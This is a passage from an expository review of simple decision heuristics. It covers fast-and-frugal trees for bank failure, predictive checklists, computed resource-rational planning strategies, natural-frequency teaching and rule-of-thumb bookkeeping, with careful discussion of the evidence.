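3. Does the bank have less than about $177 billion of wholesale funding, which is money from other financial institutions and markets? If so, it gets a green flag. If not, go on.
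4. Are its loans less than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, it gets a green flag, and if not, a red one.

The first two questions are about how much loss a bank can absorb. Good answers to both are not enough for a green flag, because a bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash. Most cash crises start with wholesale lenders, so a bank that borrows little from them is safer. A bank that borrows a lot from them passes only if it hasn't lent far more than its customers have deposited.

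The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed state support, gets a red flag at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%. Its answers to the second and fourth questions would have looked healthy, and a regression might have let them offset the low leverage ratio. The American bank Wachovia passes the first two questions. It has too much wholesale funding to get a green flag at the third, but gets a green flag at the fourth because its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits. Wachovia still failed, partly because of its large holdings of risky mortgages, which none of the four questions covers.

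Overall, the tree caught 82% of the failing banks and cleared 50% of the survivors. Suppose a supervisor used it on 250 banks, 50 of which were going to fail, and it did equally well:

| | Will fail | Will survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag | 41 | 100 | 141 |
| Green flag | 9 | 100 | 109 |

Only 29% of the banks with a red flag would fail, compared with 20% of all 250. The green flags would be more informative, since only 8% of the banks with one would fail. So many false alarms are acceptable if a red flag only leads someone to take a closer look at the bank's books, and if missing a failure is very costly. They would not be acceptable if the supervisor published the flags, because the 100 sound banks with red flags would suffer and some might face a run.

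The leverage ratio alone catches 74% of failures with a false alarm rate of 35%. Among the same 250 banks, it would catch 37 failures and raise 70 false alarms. Adding the other three questions catches four more failures but raises 30 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed failure is at least seven and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Aikman and colleagues acknowledge that the single ratio does slightly better when hits and false alarms count equally. They prefer the tree partly because a supervisor who watches only one number would miss risks elsewhere, and banks could exploit that.

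The 82% and 50% may be too optimistic, because the cut-offs come from the same banks the tree was tested on. Aikman and colleagues therefore also used a fixed procedure to build trees on 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The trees did about as well as a regression, which did better with four indicators but tended to do worse with three. Trees arranged by economic judgement did slightly better than those built by the procedure, but the people who arranged them already knew how the crisis had unfolded. It is not yet known how well such a tree would predict the next crisis.

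### A checklist for hospital readmission

A checklist with a cut-off is a form of tallying. Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, had a computer search medical records for the most accurate list of up to eight items, along with the number of ticks that should count as a warning. To predict whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days, the search produced a list of six items:

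- at least one admission in the past year
- at least 14 bed days
- a stay of eight days or more
- chronic or uncontrolled pain
- mood problems in the past five years
- substance abuse in the past month

Three or more ticks predict readmission. On patients outside the training data, the checklist was wrong 34% of the time, compared with 33% for a regression and 37% for XGBoost, a machine-learning method whose models are too complicated for people to follow. XGBoost had an error of only 14% on its training data, so it had overfitted. The checklist's error on its training data was 33%, almost the same as on new patients.

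All three methods are fairly inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues balanced the data to make readmissions half of the cases, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. On an ordinary ward, where readmissions are rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false. A hospital might still use the list to decide whom to phone after discharge, but it would be a poor reason for delaying a discharge.

Checklists did much worse on some other tasks. In predicting deaths among patients with kidney failure, the checklist had an error of 34%, compared with 25% for XGBoost. But an eight-item list for post-traumatic stress disorder agreed with the standard 20-question form for 91% of new patients. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the items as causes. For example, discharging a patient on day seven would remove a tick from the checklist but wouldn't make the patient less likely to return to hospital.

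### How a good rule fails

A rule can stop working because the environment changes. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio was a weaker predictor among American banks, which had to meet a legal minimum before the crisis. More generally, an indicator may lose its value once regulators rely on it, because banks then have a reason to make it look good.

Complicated methods can cope with change even worse than simple rules do. Aikman and colleagues simulated rules for how much capital banks must hold against losses on loans, using default records from 1920 to 2011. One method estimated risk from the previous five years, so it let capital run down in calm periods, and losses exceeded capital ten times as often as intended. A flat rule of £8 of capital per £100 lent was always enough for a typical set of loans, although it required about 50% more capital. For the riskiest loans, however,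 the flat rule set capital too low in 30% of years, compared with 6% for the complicated method.

Rules can also fail when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. A cut-off that gives the fewest errors overall may miss too many patients who are about to die. For the kidney patients, Zhang and colleagues therefore made another checklist that missed no more than 20% of deaths in the training data. When they tried it on other patients, it gave a false alarm for 53% of the survivors. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what doctors do after a warning, so they need to decide how they will respond before anyone chooses the cut-off.

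A third danger is using a rule on people for whom its cues don't predict well, a problem that a single accuracy figure can hide. The same kidney checklist missed 22% of deaths overall, but 62.5% in the worst-served of six groups defined by sex and race. The test set had only about 350 patients, so the figure for a single group is very rough. Zhang and colleagues then required the search to limit differences between groups. This cut the gap in false alarm rates between Black women and white men from 54.5 to 30.6 percentage points, but produced more false alarms overall.

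### Choosing among rules

Someone who knows several rules has to choose which one to use, and critics argue that this is the hardest part. Many supporters of simple heuristics believe that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of them, which evolution and learning have matched to the environment. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, modelled such a toolbox as a set of fast-and-frugal trees, plus another tree to choose among them. They proved that finding a toolbox that works acceptably well is NP-hard. This means no method can be sure of finding one in a practical amount of time as the problem grows, unless many other problems thought to be hard turn out to be easy.

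Four yes-or-no questions can go in 24 orders, and each of the first three can have its exit on either side, which makes 192 possible trees. With all 11 of the indicators that Aikman and colleagues collected, there would be about 41 billion, even with the cut-offs fixed. A clever method may be able to skip most of the possibilities, so large numbers alone don't make a search hard, but the proof implies that no such shortcut works in every case.

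The result holds even if a good toolbox exists, the standard for success is low and the environment changes only one small step at a time. A small change in the environment can require rearranging the whole toolbox, so someone who improves it bit by bit may get stuck with a bad one. Rich and colleagues conclude that the theory has not explained how people come to have good heuristics, though they don't claim the theory is false.

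The objection is much less serious for teaching. Rich and colleagues themselves say that researchers can pair a heuristic with a task without much difficulty. A course that teaches one rule for one named task needs only one such pairing, and its designers can test the rule before they teach it. The difficulty returns when learners want to use the rule for another task, because they have to judge for themselves whether it fits.

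Supporters reply that people can learn to make this judgement. *When to use which heuristic* proposes that people gradually learn from experience to use fallible heuristics rationally. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) tested 2,368 people across 50 versions of a gambling game. Participants adapted their strategies to the version they were playing, largely in line with a computer-derived standard, but they tended to gather too little information, and some gambled without looking at any. Memory also limits which heuristics people can use. For example, someone betting on tennis can back the player whose name they recognise only if they have heard of one player and not the other.

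These replies are consistent with the proof, because it is about guaranteed success in any environment and people may live in easier ones. Rich and colleagues accept this possibility and want researchers to find out what makes an environment easy enough. The gambling game is probably an easy case, since players knew the odds and the price of each piece of information. People deciding about a pension or a medical test often don't know these things.

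Courses can reduce the difficulty by teaching when a rule applies as well as how to use it. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball player can catch a high ball by watching it and running at a speed that keeps the angle of gaze constant. This works only when the ball is already high in the air. If it has just left the bat, the player should run so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate. A beginner who had learned only the first rule would run to the wrong place, even when following it perfectly.

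## Computing the best strategy for a limited mind

Researchers who build a rule by hand have to think of it before they can test it. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, describe this search as slow and error-prone, and use a computer instead. They specify the decision, the steps of thinking a person could take, and a penalty for each step. The computer then calculates which steps are worth taking, in what order, and when the person should stop thinking and choose.

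### A score that includes the cost of thinking

To search for the best strategy, a computer needs an exact definition of "best". Resource rationality, a framework that the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, provides one: the best strategy has the highest expected decision quality minus the cost of deciding. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, write this as a score:

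RR(h, e) = E[R | h, e] − λ · E[N | h, e]

Here h is the strategy and e is the environment in which someone uses it. E[R | h, e] is the expected reward from the decisions the strategy leads to, E[N | h, e] is the expected number of thinking steps, and λ is the penalty for each step.

In Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π, the subtraction makes guessing the best strategy if working out the digit takes more effort than the prize is worth. As with ecological rationality, a strategy's score depends on the environment.

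Psychologists also use the framework to explain behaviour, by assuming that the brain already uses its limited resources well. Teaching is useful where that assumption fails, because a computed strategy is worth teaching only if it scores higher than what people already do.

### A route-planning game

Callaway and colleagues tested their method on a computer game in which the player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge. The player picks one of three directions. Each leads through a first and a second location and then forks to two final destinations, which makes 12 locations in all. Every location holds a gain or a loss, and the four possible values at each step are equally likely:

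- first step: −4, −2, +2 or +4
- second step: −8, −4, +4 or +8
- final destination: −48, −24, +24 or +48

The values are hidden at first. Players can pay $1 to click on a location and see its value, but only before the spider starts moving. Each click stands for a moment of thought about what would happen at that location, so the clicks make planning visible. The largest values come last because Callaway and colleagues wanted the game to resemble choices, such as whether to start a difficult manuscript or watch a video, in which the immediate feelings matter much less than the later result.

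The score of a simple strategy in this game takes only a little probability to work out:

| Strategy | Expected reward | Expected looks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a path at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look at the three first steps and take the best | 2.6 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Look at all 12 locations and take the best path | 45.3 | 12 | 33.3 |
| Look at all six destinations and take the best | 43.0 | 6 | 37.0 |
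| Look at destinations one by one and stop at +48 | 43.0 | 3.3 | 39.7 |

Looking at everything always reveals the best path, but the last few looks cost more than they bring in. Players who check only the next step do slightly worse than those who guess.

### The value of one more look

The same arithmetic shows which location to look at first. Before the first look, every path has an expected value of 0. If the player looks at a destination and finds +24 or +48, they will go there. If they find a loss, they will go somewhere else, which still has an expected value of 0. The look is therefore worth:

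¼ × 24 + ¼ × 48 − 1 = 17

The corresponding figures are 2 for a second-step location and 0.5 for a first-step one, so the player should start with a second-step location. Each figure is a value of computation, the expected improvement in the final decision from one more step of thinking, minus that step's cost.

Suppose the first look shows +24. Another destination can improve on this only if it holds +48. That would add 24 and happens a quarter of the time, so a second look is worth ¼ × 24 − 1 = 5 after subtracting its $1 cost. Checking the route to the +24 isn't worth a dollar, because even the worst route loses only 12. That leaves a total of 12, which is better than the 0 the player can expect elsewhere.

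If the first look shows +48, the player should stop. The worst route would leave 36, and no single further look could change the decision.

Judging each look on its own can go wrong, however, when two pieces of information are useful only together. Suppose someone can have €100 for certain or make an investment with two hidden payments, each equally likely to be €0 or €60. Looking at a payment costs €1. One look can't change the choice, because even if it shows €60, the investment's expected value rises only to €90, so the look on its own is worth −€1. But someone who looks at the second payment whenever the first is €60 will discover a €120 investment a quarter of the time. This plan gains an average of €5 over taking the €100 and requires an average of one and a half looks, so it is worth €3.50.

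### Treating thoughts as actions

To take later looks into account, Callaway and colleagues use a metalevel Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a chain of decisions, in which each action brings a reward or a cost and leads to a new situation. In the metalevel version the actions are steps of thinking, and the situations are states of belief. The model has four parts:

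| Part | Meaning | In the web game |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Everything the person might know at some point | Which locations the player has seen, and their values |
| Computations | The available steps of thinking, plus the option to stop | Clicking on an unseen location, or starting to move |
| Transitions | How each step changes the person's beliefs | A click reveals one of four values, each with a probability of ¼ |
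| Rewards | The cost of each step, and the expected value of acting on the final beliefs | −1 for a click, and the expected total of the most promising path on stopping |

A strategy is then a rule that assigns a computation to every possible state of belief. The value of performing computation c in belief state b is:

Q(b, c) = E[r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, b′ is the new belief state, and c′ is the next computation. Q is the immediate reward of a computation plus the value of the best next computation, averaged over what the first one might reveal. The best strategy always picks the computation with the highest Q.

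The computer calculates Q by backward induction, starting at the end. Suppose the player has found +24 but no +48, and one destination is still unseen. Stopping is worth 24. Ignoring ties, looking is worth ¼ × 48 + ¾ × 24 − 1 = 29. The computer then uses the 29 to calculate the value of looking one step earlier, when two destinations are unseen, which is ¼ × 48 + ¾ × 29 − 1 = 32.75. That is 8.75 more than stopping, compared with 5 for a single look, because a player who doesn't find +48 on the first look can look again.

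For the whole game, the calculation gives this strategy:

1. Look at the final destinations, one at a time.
2. On finding +48, go there immediately, without checking the way.
3. If all six destinations have been seen and one is better than the rest, go there.
4. If several are tied for best, look at the locations leading to them, working backwards from the destinations, until one path is ahead.

Working backwards makes sense because second-step values vary more than first-step values and are therefore more likely to break the tie.

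The strategy is short because the game has a clear structure. Callaway and colleagues also made a version in which every location, wherever it is, holds −10, −5, +5 or +10. The best strategy for that version favours paths that already look promising and locations that several paths share, with a complicated rule for when to stop. Few people could memorise this strategy from a description.

### Scaling up by choosing a goal first

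Each of the 12 locations is either unseen or shows one of four values, so the web game has 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million, belief states. Many are equivalent, but every extra location multiplies the total by five, so backward induction soon becomes impossible.

An earlier method, Bayesian Metalevel Policy Search, estimates the value of looking at a location instead of calculating it exactly. Ignoring cost, the true value lies between the benefit of that one look and the benefit of knowing everything. The method takes a weighted mix of those two benefits and the benefit of knowing everything on the paths through that location, then subtracts the cost. The computer tries different weights to find those with the best score. The method can handle larger problems than backward induction, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of locations.

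Consul and colleagues reduced the work by splitting the problem in two. The computer first looks for a strategy for choosing a destination, then for one that plans the way there. They compare this to a school pupil who decides on a career before working out how to enter it. With M destinations and N locations on the way to each, the number of computations to compare drops from about M × N to M + N. In their largest benchmark, with 5 destinations and 17 locations leading to each, it drops from 85 to 22.

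| Method | Score with 5 destinations | Seconds per problem | Largest problem solvable in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy search, not split | 204 | 203 | 36 locations |
| Policy search, split | 206 | 9.3 | 180 locations |
| One-look method, split | 207 | 14.6 | 2,520 locations |

The differences between these scores are not statistically significant, so the split saved time without measurably lowering the score. Consul and colleagues also found a way to merge neighbouring locations during the calculation without changing the result. This cut the time for the split policy search to 0.27 seconds and raised its limit to 540 locations.

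On the same kind of problem, people averaged 125 points, and the best conventional search algorithm reached 157. The computed strategy again starts with the destinations, but stops when it finds one that is good enough and then plans backwards from it. It also drops a route as soon as it finds a large loss there. The unsplit search produced the same kind of strategy, so the backward planning isn't just a result of the split.

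The split relies on destinations mattering more than the routes to them. When the values of the destinations varied about twice as much as the totals along the routes, the split strategy scored 2.5% less than the unsplit one. When they varied only about a third as much, it scored 10% less.

A rare, large loss along the route is harder to handle. In another test, every route passed through a location with a 10% chance of losing 1,500 points, and each look took 10 points off the score. Someone who picks a destination and never checks that location loses 150 points on average. A split strategy that couldn't change destinations scored −80, about the same as untrained people. Consul and colleagues then let it change destinations after finding the loss, which raised its score to 51, compared with 39 for the unsplit search. They acknowledge that this version still sticks with an above-average destination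 even when looking further might turn up a better one.

### Information that may be wrong

A click in the web game always reveals the truth, but a forecast or an expert's opinion may be mistaken. In *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments*, Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2023) developed the first method for finding resource-rational strategies when people can't fully observe their situation. In this setting, each look gives only a noisy estimate, so looking at the same place twice can be worthwhile.

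This adds so many possible beliefs that the method plans only one look ahead. At each point, the computer picks the look that would help most if the person had to decide right after it. That makes the calculation manageable, but the method could miss plans such as the one for the €120 investment, in which neither look is worthwhile alone.

### Choosing a project with five questions

Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, adapted this method to a decision that a real organisation had faced. An Iranian financial institution had to choose one of five projects. Six experts had rated every project from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the institution gave each criterion a weight:

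| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Organisational readiness | 0.47 |
| Environmental effects | 0.22 |
| Risk of investment | 0.12 |
| Strategic alliance | 0.11 |
| Social effects | 0.07 |
| Economic effects | 0.02 |

A project's total is the weighted sum of its scores on the criteria. An extra point for readiness adds 0.47 to the total, but a point for economic effects adds only 0.02.

Formal methods for combining such ratings exist, but organisations rarely use them, partly because collecting all the ratings takes so long. Many rely on brainstorming or intuition instead. A computer could make the choice, but Heindrich and Lieder think few chief executives would let it. They therefore looked for a rule a manager could follow.

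In the original analysis, all 180 ratings were free. Heindrich and Lieder assumed that a manager has to pay for each rating and can request at most five. They set the fee at $5,000, which is 0.05% of the $10 million at stake. On the scale of the project totals, where the expected result is 3.4, the fee is about 0.002 per rating. Because the fee is so small, the limit of five ratings probably affects the strategy more.

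The manager begins with an average estimate for each criterion and updates it after each answer. In the standard formula for combining uncertain numbers, a more reliable expert has more influence:

new estimate = (μ/σ² + x/σₑ²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/σₑ²)

Here μ is the old estimate, σ is its uncertainty, x is the expert's rating, and σₑ is the expert's typical error. Suppose the old estimate is 3 with an uncertainty of 1, and an expert gives a 5. If the expert's typical error is 1, the new estimate is 4. If the typical error is 2, the estimate rises only to 3.4.

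To value a question, the computer calculates how likely each of the five possible ratings is and whether it would change which project is in front. Asking about the leading project helps only if a low rating could push it into second place, and asking about any other project helps only if a high rating could put it in the lead. The computer weights the possible gains by their probabilities and subtracts a charge for the fee. It then picks the question with the highest value, or stops if none is worth asking.

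The resulting strategy is surprisingly short:

1. Ask expert 2 to rate the organisational readiness of any project.
2. If the rating is below 5, ask expert 2 about the readiness of another project.
3. If the rating is 5, ask expert 6 for a second opinion on the same project.
4. If expert 6 also gives a 5, choose that project. Otherwise, go back to expert 2 and ask about another one.
5. After five questions, choose the project with the highest estimated total.

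Experts 2 and 6 are the most reliable, and readiness has by far the largest weight. A manager who follows the rule never asks about the other five criteria. Almost anyone could follow the rule without a computer, but it is difficult to find. In a later training experiment, people who only practised the task did about as well as if they had asked questions at random, and those who were taught the rule learned only part of it.

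Heindrich and Lieder compared their method with a tree search called PO-UCT, which simulates many possible sequences of questions and answers before choosing the next question. They ran both on the same 5,000 randomly generated problems. In the table, 0 is the score for asking questions at random, and one unit is one standard deviation of the method's own scores.

| Method | Score | Seconds per problem |
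|---|---|---|
| Heindrich and Lieder's method | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Tree search, 10 steps | −0.43 | 0.02 |
| Tree search, 100 steps | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| Tree search, 1,000 steps | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| Tree search, 5,000 steps | 0.91 | 10.9 |

The advantage over the longest tree search is small, and Heindrich and Lieder expect that a search with many more steps would catch up. Speed matters because they wanted to give learners immediate feedback, and 11 seconds is too long to wait after every click. The comparison doesn't show how close the rule is to the optimum, which nobody has calculated for this problem.

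Heindrich and Lieder had no record of how the projects turned out, so they judged each expert's reliability by how closely that expert's ratings matched the average of the others. An expert who shares everyone else's mistakes would look very reliable, and a second opinion from a similar expert would add little. The rule is therefore a good way to find projects that the panel would rate highly, but those projects may not succeed. A company that wanted to teach the rule would do well to check its experts against past results first.

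### When the description is wrong

A computed strategy can be no better than the description of the problem it is computed from. Suppose the designers of the web game described it as having small values at the first step and large ones at the destinations, when the reverse was true. A player who looked at all six destinations and took the best would score −2.4, which is worse than guessing, while one who looked at the three first steps would score 28.5. A computer using the wrong description would recommend looking at the destinations, and a good teacher would make matters worse by getting people to do so.

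Such errors are likely because the descriptions come from people. If people's biases distort their decisions, the same biases can distort what they tell a researcher about those decisions. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *robust strategy discovery* project starts from this problem.

In 2020, Kemtur, Jain and colleagues proposed a way to handle biased descriptions of the environment in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies from Biased Models*. They model how a description might be biased and use Bayesian inference to infer several environments that could have produced it. The computer then looks for a strategy that does well on average across these environments, instead of the one that would be best if the description were exactly right. When the description was so biased that ordinary computer tutors no longer helped, a tutor based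 on this method still improved people's decisions.

In *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Decision Strategies from Imperfect Knowledge*, Mehta, Jain and colleagues (2022) extended the work from planning to risky choice (choices between gambles). In both areas, they found that the robust strategies helped people where strategies computed without allowing for errors were useless or even harmful.

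This reply to the objection is good but incomplete. The researchers still have to know roughly how descriptions go wrong. If a manager leaves out a criterion that nobody has thought of, the true environment won't be among the candidates, and averaging over them won't help. Heindrich and Lieder also say that nobody knows how precise the numbers in their project model need to be. They suggest adding the robust method to theirs, particularly for organisations with few records of past decisions.

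### When the optimum is out of reach

Computing the best strategy can be harder than making the decision itself. Consul and colleagues note that the value of computation is intractable in general, so for most realistic problems a computer can only approximate it. Rich and colleagues proved a similar difficulty for a toolbox of heuristics. This seems to bring back Savage's paradox, because working out how much to think also takes effort.

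The paradox is less serious for teaching, because the computer does the demanding computation in advance and the score counts only the steps that the person takes when deciding. Thousands of people can then use the same rule, but they still have to judge whether it fits a new problem, as they do with hand-made rules.

Approximation also weakens the claim that a strategy is the best. Callaway and colleagues could compute the optimum for the web game, but for larger problems, researchers can say only that a strategy beat people and the other methods they tried. That may be enough for a course, since a rule can be worth teaching without being optimal. But a computed rule then needs testing against good hand-made ones. Heindrich and Lieder compared their computed strategy with random questions and a tree search, but not with a simple rule that an experienced manager might suggest, such as asking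 the most trusted expert about the most important criterion for all five projects.

### What a fee leaves out

The methods also depend on the value assigned to the effort of thinking. In the web game, Callaway and colleagues charge $1 per click, and they acknowledge that this fee only approximates the effort of planning. They recommend measuring the time and mental effort that people spend on each piece of information.

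An error in the price may matter less than expected, at least in this game. At $7 a look, the player should stop at +24 instead of holding out for +48. Above $18, the player should not look at all. At any price below $18, the first look should still be at a destination. Similarly, Consul and colleagues found that the strategy for their larger problems stayed the same when looking at a destination cost two, five or ten times as much as looking at other locations.

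For some decisions, a fee is also fairly realistic. Consul and colleagues describe a doctor deciding whether to order a $1,000 MRI scan, and Heindrich and Lieder's experts would charge for their time. The doubts are greater for decisions people make in their heads. Players of the web game can see every value they have uncovered, so they don't have to remember the values. Someone comparing six careers has to remember earlier conclusions while thinking about the next career, and may think through the same points several times.

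Players may also think in ways that the clicks don't record. Callaway and colleagues suggest showing each value only briefly, so that players have to click again whenever they want to use it. Tracking their eye movements could help too.

The score also leaves out how hard a strategy is to learn and remember. It subtracts points for each look, but not for the effort of working out where to look next. A strategy with 50 special cases would rank above a one-line rule if it scored a fraction of a point more. One way to address this is to compute the strategy and then translate it into plain instructions. The other is to consider only strategies that people can understand, as Taub and Pianykh (2022) did for three common scheduling problems in *An alternative to the black box*. They used machine learning to produce rules that staff could read and apply themselves, and report that such rules can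 come close to the best possible results.

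## Teaching a procedure: test results, business accounts and online sources

A strategy helps people only if they can remember it and carry it out when they need it. Three of the boosts that Herzog and Hertwig list are procedures for everyday use: converting a medical test's percentages into counts, separating business money from household money, and checking an unfamiliar website by finding out what others say about it. Researchers have taught all three to real learners. For the first two, they also taught other people the standard theory, so the simple method can be compared with it.

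### Turning percentages into counts

To find out how likely someone with certain symptoms is to be ill, a learner takes five steps:

1. Imagine a round number of patients, such as 100.
2. Split them into those who are ill and those who are not.
3. Work out how many in each group have the symptoms.
4. Add up everyone with the symptoms.
5. Divide the number of ill patients with symptoms by that total.

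In the sepsis problem, these steps lead to 8 ÷ 17, or 47%. Statistics courses usually teach Bayes' theorem instead, which combines the percentages directly (10% of patients are ill, and the symptoms appear in 80% of them and 10% of the others):

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 = 47%

Both methods multiply the same numbers, but someone using the formula has to remember where each percentage goes and work out that 90% of the patients are healthy, a figure missing from the question. With counts, the learner can follow each group of patients from one step to the next.

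Learning to do this is more useful than having a leaflet with the counts already filled in, because the right counts differ from place to place. Suppose a patient has the same symptoms at a clinic where only 1% of patients have sepsis. Of 1,000 patients there, 10 have sepsis and 8 of them show the symptoms, but so do 99 of the other 990. The patient's chance of having sepsis is 8 in 107, or about 7%. Someone who relied on the first clinic's leaflet would estimate it at 47%.

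Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a course of this kind in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). Their computer tutorial taught some people to turn percentages into counts and others to put the percentages into Bayes' theorem. The people who learned to use counts improved more at first. The two groups were about equally good at applying what they had learned to new problems, but the people trained on counts kept more of their gains in tests up to 15 weeks later.

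In Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, experimenters taught 113 students to solve a problem about mammograms, using either the theorem or one of three layouts for counts: a two-by-two table, a grid or a tree. The students read instructions, watched a demonstration and could ask questions. This time, all four groups did equally well on new problems straight after the training. Four weeks later, the students who had learned the theorem again solved fewer than the others.

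With fewer than 30 students per method, Ruscio could easily have missed a modest difference on the first day. Or the formula may be no harder to follow when a teacher is there to answer questions. Either way, a lecturer who tests a class only at the end of the lesson would miss the main benefit of teaching students to use counts, which appears later.

Most research on natural frequencies studies how to display information, not how to teach people to use it. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of 35 articles. On average, about 4% of people solved such problems when they saw percentages and about 24% did when they saw counts, so most still got them wrong. Medical students do better, and on harder problems with several tests or possible diseases, counts raised their share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points.

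People trained on easy problems can also solve some harder ones. After learning to use counts for one test with two possible results, learners solved 81% of problems with two tests. They solved only 40% of problems in which a single test had three possible results, perhaps because those problems require a different set of branches.

The layout of the counts matters too. Researchers in Germany tested four courses on 515 law and medical students. One used the probability tree familiar from German schools, which has percentages on its branches. The other three used counts, presented on their own, in a square divided into areas, or in a "double tree". All four courses improved students' reasoning, and the double tree worked best. It was also the only one that worked equally well regardless of students' earlier maths results.

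For the sepsis problem, a double tree starts with 100 patients and splits them into 10 ill and 90 healthy ones. It then splits these into four groups: 8 ill patients with symptoms, 2 ill without, 9 healthy with symptoms and 81 healthy without. Below that, it combines the four groups into 17 patients with symptoms and 83 without. A learner can see that 8 of the 10 ill patients have symptoms and that 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms are ill. People who get the problem wrong often mistake the first proportion for the second.

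Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that the mind evolved to learn from cases it meets one at a time, so counts suit it better than percentages. Their critics think counts help because they make it obvious how one group is contained in another. If the critics are right, a good diagram should also help people who are using percentages, and McDowell and Jacobs found that diagrams improved performance with both counts and percentages. Teachers can use counts and a diagram together whichever explanation is right.

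For patients, the bigger problem is getting the percentages. Word problems include all three, but a patient has to find out how common the disease is among similar people and how often the test is wrong. Doctors and HIV counsellors may not be much help, because they often assume that a positive HIV test makes infection certain, even in a scenario where the chance is only about 70%. If they tell a patient only that infection is certain, the patient has no percentages to convert.

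### Two drawers instead of a ledger

Owners of very small businesses often keep the shop's money and the family's money together. If the purse is empty at the end of the month, the owner can't tell whether the shop lost money or the family spent it. A conventional course would teach bookkeeping. A simpler one teaches a routine:

1. Keep the business's cash in one drawer and the household's in another.
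2. Pay yourself a fixed salary from the business drawer.
3. If you move money between the drawers for any other reason, leave an IOU.
4. At the end of the month, count the business drawer and allow for the IOUs. The change since last month is roughly your profit.

Suppose the business drawer held 4,000 pesos at the start of the month and holds 5,500 at the end, along with an IOU for 500 that the family borrowed. The business has made about 2,000 pesos on top of the owner's salary.

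This is cruder than proper accounting. An owner who buys 1,000 pesos of extra stock on the last day has less cash but is no poorer, so the drawer makes the month look worse than it was. But an owner can understand every figure in a ledger and still never fill it in. In *Keeping It Simple*, Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) tested which course would change what owners do.

The researchers worked with ADOPEM, a bank in the Dominican Republic that lends mainly to people on low incomes. They chose 1,193 of its clients who had shown some interest in training, and randomly selected 402 to be offered an accounting course and 404 to be offered a course in rules of thumb. The other 387 got no training. Nine in ten of the 1,193 clients were women, and many ran small shops, beauty salons or food stalls. Half of the clients sold less than about $85 worth of goods a week.

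The two courses met for three hours a week and began with the same three classes on saving, spending and debt. The accounting course then spent three weeks on bookkeeping, while the other spent two weeks on separating money and estimating profits. A survey firm interviewed the owners at least a year after the courses ended. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between owners who were offered a course and those who weren't.

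| | No course | Accounting | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps business and personal cash apart | 71% | 0 | +8 |
| Keeps accounting records | 58% | +4 | +11 |
| Keeps separate accounts for business and home | 50% | +3 | +12 |
| Sets aside cash for business expenses | 48% | +7 | +12 |
| Makes an error when reporting sales or profits | 50% | −4 | −9 |

These figures cover everyone who was offered classes, and fewer than half of them attended even one. If the offer had no effect on those who didn't attend, the effect on those who did was more than twice as large.

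Owners who were taught to keep records may say they do even if they don't, so Drexler and colleagues also looked for answers that couldn't be true, such as higher sales in a bad week than in an average one (last row). Owners who only want to please an interviewer would find it much harder to give consistent numbers. Those who were offered the rule-of-thumb course made fewer of these errors, which suggests that some of them really were keeping better track of their money.

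All five effects of the rule-of-thumb course are statistically significant, while the accounting course has only one significant effect, on setting cash aside. These results don't establish that the rule-of-thumb course was better, though Herzog and Hertwig describe it as more effective than conventional training. A significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. On an index of 14 business practices, the rule-of-thumb course had about twice the effect of the accounting course, but the difference could well be chance (p = 0.195).

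The case for the simple course is stronger among owners who started out managing their money badly. In the quarter of businesses with the worst practices at the start, the index rose by 0.28 with the rules and 0.07 with accounting, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.010). Drexler and colleagues planned this comparison before they collected the final data, so they did not find it by trying one group after another.

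The accounting course may even have harmed these owners. Their reported sales in bad weeks were about 2,500 pesos lower than those of similar owners without a course. Perhaps they wasted time on methods they couldn't master. Or the course may have corrected an inflated idea of their sales, but then they should have made fewer reporting errors, and they seem to have made more. Drexler and colleagues could not rule out either explanation.

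It is less clear whether the rule-of-thumb course raised revenue. Across all the revenue measures, owners in the rule-of-thumb group did slightly better than those without a course, by 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the gain came in bad weeks, when they sold about 980 pesos more than the control group, which averaged about 5,200. But the rule-of-thumb group had started with somewhat lower sales, and the gain is significant only after adjusting for that. The owners also decided for themselves what counted as a bad week, and the course may have changed how they decided.

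Some of the extra sales probably came from competitors. A business's revenue fell slightly for each additional owner within half a kilometre who was in the same line of business and had been offered training. The country as a whole would then gain less than the owners who took the course did.

Hurricanes and a tropical storm struck during the study, and many clients closed their businesses or left the country. The interviewers reached 87% of the owners, of whom 78% still had a business. If the missing owners were very different from the rest, the estimated effects could be too high or too low. The effect on business practices remains under moderate assumptions about the missing owners, but the effect on revenue is more sensitive to those assumptions.

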